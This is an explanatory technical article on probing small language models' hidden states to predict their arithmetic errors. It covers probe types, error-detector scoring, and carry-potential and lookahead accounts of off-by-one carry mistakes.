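# Internal signals that predict a language model's own arithmetic errors

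## How a language model adds, and how a probe reads its hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Given "123 + 392 + 136 =", it continues with a number, often the right one. No programmer wrote an addition routine into it, so it learned whatever procedure it uses while learning to predict text. That procedure is fragile. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested three open models on sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers and found that accuracy dropped sharply as the number of operands grew.

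When a language model is about to write a wrong digit, its hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer) often contain information that a small classifier can learn to use to predict the error. Nearly all the hidden-state evidence on addition comes from small open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), working without a calculator or any other tool.

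### From text to digit scores

A model receives text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B split every number into single digits, so they read 147 as three tokens and write the answer 402 in three steps. Llama-3-8B usually groups digits in threes, so it reads 147 as one token and writes 402 in one step. Models that use single-digit tokens are easier to study because each step produces one digit and each hidden state corresponds to one column of the sum. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rely on this property of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 in *The Shape of Addition*, and they suspect that the signals for several columns are mixed together in models with longer number tokens.

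The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B, 36 in Qwen3-4B). Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how the operand digits reach the position of the equals sign. The feed-forward block then processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of that sum for one token at one layer. In Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, it contains 4,096 numbers.

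After the last layer, the model performs a step called unembedding. It holds one fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it takes the dot product of the final hidden state with each of them (multiply matching entries, then add up the products). This gives each token a score, or logit, and another function converts the scores into probabilities. In an addition, the likely candidates are in practice the ten digits, and under the usual test setting the model writes the one with the highest score. It then appends that digit to the input and repeats the whole computation for the next one, without going back to change earlier digits. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) says that the model "commits" to each token, and gives the example of a sentence that opens "Pluto is the smallest", which is hard to finish truthfully.

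### 123 + 392 + 136, column by column

The school method of addition works column by column from the right. In each column, it adds the operand digits to get the raw sum, then adds the input carry from the column to the right. It writes the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column.

| Column | Operand digits | Raw sum | Input carry | Total | Correct digit | Carry passed left |
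|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3, 2, 6 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 2, 9, 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1, 3, 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The answer is 651. With $r$ for the raw sum and $c$ for the input carry, the correct digit is

$$s = (r + c) \bmod 10,$$

where "mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten, and the carry passed left is $\lfloor (r + c)/10 \rfloor$, the same division with the remainder thrown away. Two operands can produce a carry of 0 or 1; three can produce 0, 1 or 2.

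A language model works in the opposite direction, writing the hundreds digit first. The hidden state at the equals sign therefore has to produce a 6, which includes a carry from the tens column, whose digit has not been written yet. Without the carry, the answer would begin with 5. All the operand digits are already in the text, but the model has to compute the carry in a single pass through its layers, without writing down any intermediate results.

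How far right you have to look to determine a digit depends on the problem. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column alone determines the carry into the hundreds, because its digits sum to 14, the units column can add at most 2, and any total from 14 to 16 carries 1. The problem 147 + 255, which Baeumel and colleagues use, is harder. Its tens digits sum to 9, so the hundreds digit is 3 or 4 depending on whether the units column produces a carry. It does (7 + 5 = 12), so the answer is 402. In longer numbers, a run of columns that each sum to 9 can make the first digit depend on the last pair. Wen and colleagues condense everything to the right of a column into one number, the carry potential, which is 1.51 for the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136.

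### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict one quantity from a model's hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. The probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) are typical. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on 800 additions such as 652 + 185 and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign in every layer. They labelled each hidden state with a quantity such as the hundreds digit of the correct sum. They then fitted the probe's weights to the labels on 70% of the problems and measured its accuracy on the other 30%. They trained a separate probe for each layer, so a rise in accuracy from one layer to the next shows where the information becomes readable.

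A probe must be tested on problems it wasn't trained on, because it can have enough weights to fit its training labels perfectly without learning anything. On a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, even the simple probe described next has about 41,000 weights when it must tell ten digits apart, and a small neural network can easily have two million. Sun and colleagues trained on only 560 problems. The layer must also be chosen carefully, because the best of 26 test scores will look good partly by luck. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, therefore picks the layer on a separate development set.

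Most probes in this field are either logistic regressions or small neural networks. A logistic regression for digits holds one weight vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ per digit and returns the digit whose vector gives the largest dot product with the hidden state $\mathbf{x}$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \; \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}.$$

This is the same operation as the model's own unembedding, but with weights fitted for a different purpose. It can separate groups of hidden states only with flat boundaries. The small neural network, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), adds an intermediate layer that sets negative values to zero before the final scores are computed. In Sun and colleagues' version, this layer is 512 units wide. The extra layer lets the probe draw bent boundaries and combine several pieces of information. It also makes a success harder to interpret, since the probe may be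 computing part of the result itself instead of reading it from the hidden state.

Researchers also use linear regressors and circular probes. A linear regressor outputs a single number, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b$, which researchers round to the nearest digit. It predicted the hundreds digit poorly at every layer in Sun and colleagues' experiments, plausibly because the hidden states for the ten digits lay roughly on a ring, and projecting a ring onto a line doesn't keep the digits in order. Their circular probe suits this arrangement because it projects the hidden state onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit. A probe may therefore fail even when the hidden state contains the information, because the probe's form doesn't match how the information is arranged.

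### Readable information and used information

If a probe scores well, the hidden state contains information that a small function can extract, but the model may not use it. The unembedding scores the ten digits with only ten dot products, so a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can hold plenty of information that barely affects those scores. A hidden state can therefore lead to a wrong digit even when a probe reads the correct digit from it.

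Another possibility is that the probe adds the numbers itself. The hidden state at the equals sign also contains information about the operands, and a flexible enough probe might use it to compute the sum. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where MLP probes recovered the individual operand digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct result did well only much deeper in the network. If the probes could do the addition, they should have been able to predict the correct result from the operands at layer 5.

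I find no reason to doubt the observation, but the inference has a gap.

Deeper layers may hold intermediate results, such as the raw sum of a column, that leave so little arithmetic to do that a probe can finish it. Sun and colleagues offer the modest interpretation that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

To show that a model uses some piece of information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In steering, they add a chosen vector to a hidden state and watch what the model writes. Wen and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a vector pointing from states that produce a 4 towards states that produce a 5 with a larger carry, and the model's preference moved from 4 to 5. They intervened at the last layer, directly before the digit scores, where a big enough push in that direction was almost bound to work, so the size of the push each state needed is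 more informative than the change in digit.

### Scoring an error detector

An error detector is a probe, or a pair of probes, that classifies the model's digit or answer as right or wrong. It raises a false alarm when it flags a right answer, and a wrong answer it doesn't flag is a missed error. Its accuracy is the share of its classifications that are correct, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tested answers were wrong. If a model errs on 5% of problems, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often use a balanced test set, with about as many wrong answers as right ones, on which the same detector scores about 50%.

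Balancing a test set between right and wrong answers makes scores comparable, but it hides how a detector performs at natural error rates. A detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of right answers has 90% accuracy on a balanced set. On 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, it catches 45 errors but also flags 95 right answers, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

Most detectors give each answer a risk score and flag the answer if its score exceeds a threshold the user picks. A lower threshold means fewer missed errors and more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The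 wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC even if its scores are far off as probabilities.

### Where the idea came from

Modern work begins with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. After training only on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic problems. However, they retrained the whole model together with an added output, so this was not a probe on a fixed model, and they warned that the output might reflect how hard a question is in general. Azaria and Mitchell instead left the language model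 unchanged and trained a small neural network on its hidden states from true and false statements. On topics absent from its training, the network's average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues studied free-form answers and found that error detection depends heavily on which token's hidden state is read. For one Mistral model on a mathematics dataset, AUROC rose from 0.74 at the last token of the response to 0.92 at the last token of the answer itself. Their detectors transferred poorly between tasks requiring different skills. The subtitle of *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) goes further and attributes such truthfulness signals to superficial resemblance.

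Correctness is easier to check in arithmetic than in trivia or science. Kadavath and colleagues had to mark trivia answers by comparing strings, and Azaria and Mitchell discarded 48 scientific statements because an annotator had questioned them. A sum has one right answer, which a line of code can compute. Problems are also easy to generate. Wen and colleagues produced 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, and Baeumel and colleagues built sets in which a carry runs from the units column to the hundreds, alongside sets with no carry. The intermediate steps have exact values too, whereas nobody can write down the equivalent steps for recalling the capital of Connecticut. Every column has a known raw sum and a known input carry, so researchers can train a probe on each and look for the one that goes wrong.

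## Probes that compare the digit the model will write with the correct digit

Researchers can predict a model's errors by training two probes on the same hidden state, one for the digit the model is about to write and one for the correct digit. If the probes return different digits, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues give the example of 327 + 471, which is 798. One probe returns 8 for the hundreds digit the model is going to write and the other returns 7 for the correct digit, so researchers can detect the likely error before the model writes any of the answer.

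### 800 sums, about half of them wrong

The main experiments use a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues gave it pairs of three-digit numbers to add, with sums below 1,000. The prompt contains two solved examples and an instruction to answer with a whole equation, so the model repeats both numbers before it gives the result. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the equals sign in the model's answer, one token before the first digit of the result.

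They probed only for that first digit, the hundreds. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these errors, so the restriction matters little on this task. The tens digit was wrong in about 66% of the errors and the units digit in about 16%.

A random sample of 800 sums would have contained only a handful of errors, so the researchers deliberately included a mix of right and wrong answers. They drew 100 sums for each hundreds digit the model had written, from 2 to 9, since two three-digit numbers can't add up to less than 200. Guessing the digit would therefore succeed about one time in eight, and guessing whether the answer is right about one time in two. The probes were trained on 560 sums and tested on the other 240. An accuracy of 92% on 240 sums has a margin of error of roughly three and a half percentage points, so small differences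 between probes are weak evidence that one is better.

### Reading a digit from an angle

Sun and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on each of the 26 layers. In the formulas below, $\mathbf{x}$ is the hidden state, each $\mathbf{w}$, $\mathbf{W}$ and $b$ is a learned parameter, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

| Probe | How it gets a digit from the hidden state | Weights per entry of $\mathbf{x}$ |
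|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b$, rounded | 1 |
| Circular | $\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\mathbf{x},\ \mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\mathbf{x})$, then $\hat{y} = 10\,\theta/2\pi$, rounded | 2 |
| Logistic | $\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ | 10 |
| MLP | $\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \left(\mathbf{W}_2^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_1^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + \mathbf{b}_2\right)_i$ | 512 |

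The circular probe uses two weight vectors to map the hidden state to a point on a plane. The function $\operatorname{atan2}(u, v)$ gives the angle of the point with horizontal position $v$ and height $u$, measured counterclockwise from the positive horizontal axis. The ten digits are spaced 36° apart, so 0 is at 0°, 1 is at 36°, and 7 is at 252°.

In the 327 + 471 example, with invented numbers, the probe for the correct digit might give $\mathbf{w}_1^{\top}\mathbf{x} = -2.4$ and $\mathbf{w}_2^{\top}\mathbf{x} = -1.1$. This point lies below and to the left of the centre, at 245.4°. Multiplying the angle by 10/360 gives 6.82, which rounds to 7. The probe for the model's own digit has different weight vectors, so it maps the same hidden state to a different point, such as $-2.6$ and $1.0$. That point lies at 291.0°, which gives 8.08 and rounds to 8. Doubling both projections would not change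 either digit, because the probes use only the point's direction from the centre.

The researchers chose this form after looking at the hidden states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The hundreds digits showed no clear grouping at layer 15 but formed clusters in a rough circle at layer 25.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had already found such circles for numbers in a model's input. They trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with the numbers up to 2,000 and recovered every digit of an unseen number 91% to 92% of the time, averaged over all but the earliest layers. When they repeated this with digits in other bases, accuracy was usually below 20%. They also tested whether Llama uses the circles. With a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they moved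 the hidden state of 375 to the opposite side of the circle for the tens digit, which should turn the number into 325. Across the three digit places, the model wrote exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, but random replacement achieved this in just 0.1%, so the circles have some effect on what the model writes. Sun and colleagues did not run such a test on the digits of the result.

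The two versions of the probe are trained differently. Levy and Geva fitted the projection to fixed points on the circle, so 9 and 0 are neighbours. Sun and colleagues compared $\hat{y}$ with the label as ordinary numbers, so a reading of 0.1 for a 9 counts as a large error even though the two angles are only about 40 degrees apart. This hardly matters for their sums, where the first digit is never 0 or 1. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each digit a fixed direction and picking the nearest one. Such a probe found the last digit of number tokens with 84% accuracy in a model trained on nine-digit addition but only 11%, near chance, in one trained on three-digit addition, which suggests that not every model learns the circle.

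Other work also suggests that some early probes failed to read numbers because they were the wrong kind. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) attribute the failures to methods that didn't fit the wave-like patterns in number embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input to the first layer). Their probe recovered the input numbers almost perfectly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes of this type also work on later layers, in six models from three families.

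### Both digits are readable in the late layers

The circular, logistic and MLP probes predicted the digit Gemma was about to write better from layer to layer, levelling off at about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers. The linear probe did poorly at every layer. Results for the correct digit were nearly the same, with the first three probes again above 90%.

The 92% for the model's own digit looks low. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's unembedding is itself a logistic probe for this digit, so weights that score 100% on the last layer must exist. 560 examples weren't enough to find them. Some of the errors on the correct digit probably have the same cause.

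The result for the correct digit is more surprising. About half the answers in the test set are wrong, so a probe that copied the model's digit would score about 50%. A probe with 90% accuracy must find the correct digit for at least 80% of the problems the model got wrong, even if it is right on all the others. So in most cases where Gemma wrote the wrong hundreds digit, a simple function of its hidden state gave the right one.

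Wen and colleagues later trained logistic probes on a harder case, the fifth digit of the sum of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. At the last layer, the probes reached 98.81% for the model's digit and 94.85% for the correct digit. The 94.85% is not directly comparable with the Gemma result because they balanced each data set by the quantity the probe had to predict. In the set for the correct digit, the model's answers were therefore not necessarily wrong in half of the examples, and a probe that copied the model's digit could have scored well above 50%.

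A probe trained directly to tell right answers from wrong ones reached only 82.41%. That is clearly below the best results on Gemma, but the experiments also differ in the model, the number and length of the operands, the position of the digit and the type of probe, so we can't tell what caused the gap. The position could well matter, because Sun and colleagues read only the first digit, and Wen and colleagues found that errors at the first position follow a different pattern from errors in the middle of a number, which they attribute to less uncertainty about the carry.

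### Five error detectors

Sun and colleagues built five error detectors from these parts. Three use a pair of separately trained probes (two circular, two logistic or two MLP) and flag an error when their outputs differ. This comparison needs no training on past errors, though the probe for the correct digit needs correct sums as labels. The fourth detector is a single MLP trained only on whether the answer was right. The fifth is a joint circular detector, which uses two circular probes trained together and converts the difference between their angles into a probability.

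All five probes were close to chance (50%) in the early layers and improved substantially in the later ones, with most ending above 90%. The best reached 95.4%, and its accuracy hardly depended on the prompt. It was 95.8% with one solved example and 94.6% with none.

A pair of probes can detect errors well even though each probe makes mistakes. Suppose each one misreads 8% of the hidden states, independently of the other. When the model's answer is right, the probes return the same digit only about 85% of the time, so the detector raises a false alarm on the other 15%. When the answer is wrong, a misreading usually does no harm, because the probes only have to disagree. For example, if the model is about to write 8, the correct digit is 7 and one probe misreads its digit as a 5, the detector still flags the error. If the misreadings fall evenly on the other digits, the detector catches about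 98% of the errors, and its accuracy on a test set where half the answers are wrong is about 91%, with most of its mistakes being false alarms.

The joint circular detector is harder to understand, because its published formula doesn't do what the description suggests. The formula is

$$\hat{y}_c = \sigma(\theta_1 - \theta_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where an output near 1 should mean a right answer and an output near 0 a wrong one. If the angles stand for digits, a right answer makes them equal, and the output is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, exactly undecided. In the example above, the model's digit is too high and the angles differ by 45.6°, or 0.80 radians, so the output is 0.69. If the model's digit were too low by the same angle, the output would be 0.31. The two errors fall on opposite sides of 0.5, with the right answers between them, and no single threshold can separate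 the right answers from both. Using the size of the difference without its sign would solve the problem.

The printed formula may leave out an absolute value. But the detector could also work as printed, because joint training doesn't require the angles to represent digits. It can learn any two angles whose difference is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. In that case, it would be a general classifier of right and wrong answers that doesn't compare digits.

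The single MLP may also use any cue that correlates with errors, including one that only indicates a hard problem. The three pairs of separately trained probes are therefore the clearest evidence that comparing two digits can reveal an error.

### Does the probe find the correct digit or compute it?

With their control at layer 5, Sun and colleagues wanted to exclude the possibility that a probe adds the operands itself. Their MLP probes read the six operand digits with these accuracies:

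| Digit | First operand | Second operand |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Tens | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Units | 95.0% | 100% |

The hundreds and tens digits of the two numbers are usually enough to find the first digit of the sum, because the units matter only when the tens digits add up to 9. If the misreadings are independent, all four of these digits are readable in about 82% of the problems. A probe that could add should therefore predict the correct digit with about 80% accuracy at layer 5, but the probes reached high accuracy only much deeper in the model.

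In the control, an MLP with 512 units trained on 560 sums doesn't learn to add two numbers from their representations in layer 5, which rules out that such a probe does the whole addition itself. More training data might change that, since adding two numbers is harder to learn than reading one digit. The control also doesn't rule out that a probe in a late layer finishes the sum by combining the raw sum of the hundreds column with the carry.

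Even the logistic probe could do this. The sums stay below 1,000, so the hundreds column never adds up to more than 9 and a carry just raises the digit by one. If the raw sum is 6, the probe's weights can give 6 and 7 equally high scores and let the carry decide between them. A signal for "carry" slightly raises the scores of larger digits, and a signal for "no carry" slightly lowers them. Wen and colleagues could read both quantities from the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the last digit of the raw sum with 98.60% accuracy and the input carry with 96.84%.

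This fits Sun and colleagues' cautious interpretation that the probes refine partial information that the model's last step may not fully use. A warning of an error is useful whether the probe read the correct digit or finished working it out. But because the probe may have finished the work, the probes alone don't establish the stronger claim that the model "has" the right answer and fails to write it.

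### Subtraction, longer numbers and another model

These results come from one model and one narrow kind of sum, so Sun and colleagues varied both. They trained the probes on a mixture of 800 additions and 800 subtractions, and accuracy was comparable to that on addition alone. They did not test multiplication or division.

They also widened the range of the operands to 100 through 99,999, using 900 problems balanced by first digit. The probes and detectors still performed strongly. However, the probes still read only the first digit of the answer, so the test did not check the other four digits of a five-digit answer.

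The other model was Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters and differs from Gemma in architecture, training data and tokenizer. As with Gemma, probes on its late layers predicted both the model's digit and the correct digit with more than 90% accuracy, and the detectors were also more than 90% accurate. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to one model, but both models are small.

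### From bare sums to word problems

People rarely give a language model a bare sum, so a useful detector should also work when the addition is part of a longer text. Sun and colleagues tested this with GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They kept the problems that need only addition, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet replace the numbers with placeholders, and filled these with random values from 100 to 999. In one resulting problem, a baker has 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour. The total is 2,645, but Gemma answered 2,745.

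Gemma had to write each step of its working as an equation. The researchers took the first wrong step from each response, or the first step if there were no mistakes. This gave 685 steps, roughly balanced between right and wrong.

Probes trained on 80% of these steps did slightly worse than on bare sums. The MLP and logistic probes still predicted the model's digit with about 92% accuracy, but the circular probe levelled off at about 85%. The best accuracies for the correct digit fell to between 80% and 90%. The detectors' accuracy stayed at or near chance until about layer 15, then rose sharply to between 80% and 90%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the story around the numbers adds noise to the hidden states.

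They then applied the detectors trained on bare sums to the word problems without retraining. Accuracy was about 85%, practically the same as for detectors trained on the word problems. The detectors therefore still work when a story precedes the equation. But the text right before the hidden state had barely changed, because the bare sums used the same kind of equation, so the test is weaker evidence that the detectors would work on sums written in another form.

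The harder test used free-form working, in which Gemma could solve the problems in a numbered list that mixed words and calculations. GPT-4.1-mini picked out the operands and the result of each step. The researchers used probes trained on bare sums with three to five digits and read the hidden state at the token just before the result. They again balanced the set so that guessing whether a result was right or wrong would score 50%.

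| Probe type | Accuracy on the model's digit | Accuracy on the correct digit | Accuracy of the pair as an error detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 85.5% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| Logistic | 87.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| Circular | 66.3% | 49.3% | 61.3% |
| Linear | 3.1% | 4.5% | not tested |

The single MLP was the best detector, at 72.1%. All these figures come from whichever layer scored highest on the test data, so they are somewhat inflated.

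Most of the drop in accuracy comes from predicting the correct digit. The logistic probe still predicts the model's own digit 87% of the time, only a few points below its result on bare sums, but it predicts the correct digit in just 64% of the steps. A detector that compares the two can't do well when its prediction of the correct digit is this unreliable. The linear probe is worse than guessing, probably because nothing keeps its output between 0 and 9.

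The joint circular detector reached 69.0%, compared with 61.3% for the separate circular pair. If the joint detector worked by comparing digits, the same poor readings should have limited it too. Its higher score may mean that it learned some other difference between right and wrong answers, although joint training might also have produced better angles.

Transfer is even weaker when the subject changes. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applied error probes trained on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to the commonsense questions of ARC-Challenge. The probes' AUROC was 0.54 to 0.55, hardly better than chance, while probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself reached 0.63 to 0.69. These probes classify a whole line of reasoning and do not compare digits, so this is only indirect evidence about addition. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a detector trained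 on sums would also catch mistakes in other subjects.

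## Carry potential and off-by-one errors

A probe can read the correct digit from a model's hidden state even when the model writes a different one. Wen and colleagues propose an explanation for this mismatch. They examined 705 sums in which Qwen3-4B wrote the fifth digit of the answer wrong. In 657 of them (93%), the digit was exactly one too high or one too low. A wrong carry produces this kind of error, so they studied how the model estimates carries.

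For these sums of three ten-digit numbers, the model's reply began with the problem and the equals sign already filled in, so the model had to continue with the result. Generation stopped at the first wrong digit. Every hidden state analysed therefore follows only correct digits, and an error in the fifth digit can't result from an earlier one.

One of their published examples has slightly longer operands:

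$$651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060.$$

The model began correctly with 131528 and then wrote a 9 instead of an 8. The operand digits in that column are 7, 9 and 2, so the raw sum is 18, and a 9 would be right if the input carry were 1. The input carry is 0 because the remaining digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, slightly less than the 1,000,000 needed for a carry.

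### Carry potential

The carry potential measures how close such a case is. It is the sum of the decimal fractions formed by the digits to the right of the column in each operand. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the fractions are 0.23, 0.92 and 0.36, which add up to 1.51. The whole-number part, 1, is the input carry. In the failed sum above, the carry potential is 0.899, so the input carry is 0.

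Wen and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of raw sums:

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j},$$

where $r_{p+j}$ is the raw sum of the column $j$ places to the right of column $p$. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column has a raw sum of 14 and contributes 1.4, and the units column has a raw sum of 11 and contributes 0.11. Each column counts a tenth as much as the one to its left.

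They hypothesize that the language model makes an imprecise estimate of the carry potential and in effect rounds it down, instead of working out the carry as a whole number. They call this the noisy quantization model. If the carry potential is 1.51, an estimate of 1.47 or 1.55 still gives the correct carry, because both round down to 1. But if the carry potential is 1.96, an estimate that is 0.04 too high gives a carry of 2 instead of 1.

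### From noise to an error rate

The formula for the error rate needs only two assumptions. The estimate is the true carry potential plus an error $\epsilon$, which follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. The carry the model uses is this estimate rounded down:

$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \epsilon \rfloor, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

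Let $\delta$ be the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point. The carry comes out too low if the error takes the estimate below the whole number underneath $\Phi$, which requires $\epsilon < -\delta$. It comes out too high if the error takes the estimate up to the next whole number, which requires $\epsilon \ge 1 - \delta$. If $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the total risk is

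$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

The formula does not distinguish a carry that is wrong by one from a carry that is wrong by more, but this hardly matters when $\sigma$ is small. To conclude that a wrong carry causes an off-by-one error, Wen and colleagues also assume that the model usually gets the column's raw sum right.

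At $\Phi = 1.51$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, both thresholds are about ten standard deviations away, so the risk is practically zero. At $\Phi = 1.96$ and the same $\sigma$, the upper threshold is only 0.04 away, or 0.8 standard deviations, so the risk is $Q(0.8)$, or 21%. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, the thresholds for $\Phi = 1.51$ are only 2.04 and 1.96 standard deviations away, and the two risks add up to 4.6%.

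| Noise level | Risk at $\Phi = 1.51$ | Risk at $\Phi = 1.96$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | practically 0 | 21% |
| 0.12 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 44% |

The risk of error is about 50% when the carry potential is 1 or 2 and falls to a flat minimum between those values. Wen and colleagues call this a bathtub curve.

### How well the curve fits

To test the formula, the researchers grouped the model's digits by carry potential, left out groups with few examples, and calculated the share of off-by-one errors in each remaining group. The best fit had a noise level of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80, meaning the curve accounted for 80% of the variation between groups.

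The curve has the right shape, but it seems to predict too few errors. Averaged over random digits, the formula gives an error rate of about $0.8\sigma$ per column, or 4% at a noise level of 0.05. A ten-digit sum has nine columns that receive a carry, so about 69% of answers should contain no carry error. In another experiment by Wen and colleagues, also with three ten-digit numbers, Qwen3-4B got only 28.1% of answers completely right. Errors other than off-by-one errors are too rare to explain the difference. Perhaps the noise level varies between columns or problems, so that a single value of $\sigma$ fits the sharp peaks but underestimates the errors elsewhere.

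The fit pools all columns, although the formula doesn't suit the first and last. The units column has nothing to its right, so its carry potential is exactly 0, and the formula would give a 50% risk of a carry of minus one, which is impossible. When Wen and colleagues analysed the first and last columns separately, both departed from the bathtub pattern.

Two other models showed the same pattern, with an R² of about 0.7. The noise level was about 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on ten-digit operands and about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit operands. Wen and colleagues take Qwen's lower noise as a sign that the larger model is more precise, since they expect longer operands to increase the noise. A small network trained only on addition also showed the pattern partway through training.

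In Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise level $\sigma$ rose from 0.05 for three operands to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. By the $0.8\sigma$ rule, these values give error rates of about 4%, 10% and 20% per column. The rule doesn't depend on the number of operands, so the increase comes entirely from refitting $\sigma$ for each case, and the rule doesn't explain it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the signal gets diluted because attention has to gather information from more places. Independent errors for each operand wouldn't be enough to explain the increase, because they would raise $\sigma$ only to about 0.06 for five operands.

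### What "noise" means without random choices

Qwen3-4B always wrote the digit with the highest score, so it gives the same answer every time it gets the same sum, unless tiny rounding differences between computers change it. A risk of 21% at a carry potential of 1.96 therefore means that about a fifth of the different sums with this carry potential fail every time, not that a particular sum fails one time in five.

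The error is fixed for each problem, so the noise level is the spread of these errors across problems. "Noise" means everything about a problem, other than its carry potential, that affects the model's estimate, such as which digits make up a raw sum. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) similarly describes errors on close carries as independent coin flips.

Since the last hidden state fixes the digit, a probe could in principle identify exactly which of the risky sums will fail. If a random process disturbed the carry after that state, a probe could at best identify which sums are risky.

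Wen and colleagues inferred $\sigma$ from the errors, which limits what the fit can prove. Any mechanism that fails mostly near whole numbers will produce a curve of roughly this shape, even without noise in the ordinary sense.

### Looking only one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues had already proposed a mechanism of this kind. In their account, the model uses the operand digits in the current column and in the next column to the right, and ignores everything further right. If the raw sum of the next column is $t$ and the largest possible carry is $c_{\max}$ (1 for two operands, 2 for three), the model picks one of two values at random:

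$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{or} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor.$$

They are usually the same. With two operands they differ only if $t$ is 9, as in 147 + 255, where the tens digits add up to 9. With three operands they differ only if $t$ is 8, 9, 18 or 19.

By contrast, the carry potential includes every column to the right, with rapidly shrinking weights. The two accounts agree on most but not all sums. The examples below have three operands, with zeros in all columns further to the right.

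| Raw sums of the next two columns | Carry potential | Risk with one-column lookahead | Risk with noise level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 11 | 1.51 | 0 | practically 0 |
| 7, 26 | 0.96 | 0 | 21% |
| 8, 2 | 0.82 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 9, 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 10, 1 | 1.01 | 0 | 42% |

In the failed twelve-digit sum, the raw sum of the next column is 6 + 0 + 1 = 7, so no possible carry could bring it to 10. The lookahead rule therefore gives no risk of a carry error, while the noise formula gives about 2%. One example can't settle which is right, but this error shouldn't happen under the strict lookahead rule.

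Baeumel and colleagues tested their rule on sums of two three-digit numbers, with 100 sums for each pattern of carries. When the tens digits didn't add up to 9, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B wrote the hundreds digit correctly at least 99% of the time. When they did, accuracy fell sharply:

| Tens digits add up to 9 | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Units column produces a carry (246 + 155) | 77% | 81% |
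| Units column produces no carry (256 + 142) | 71% | 86% |

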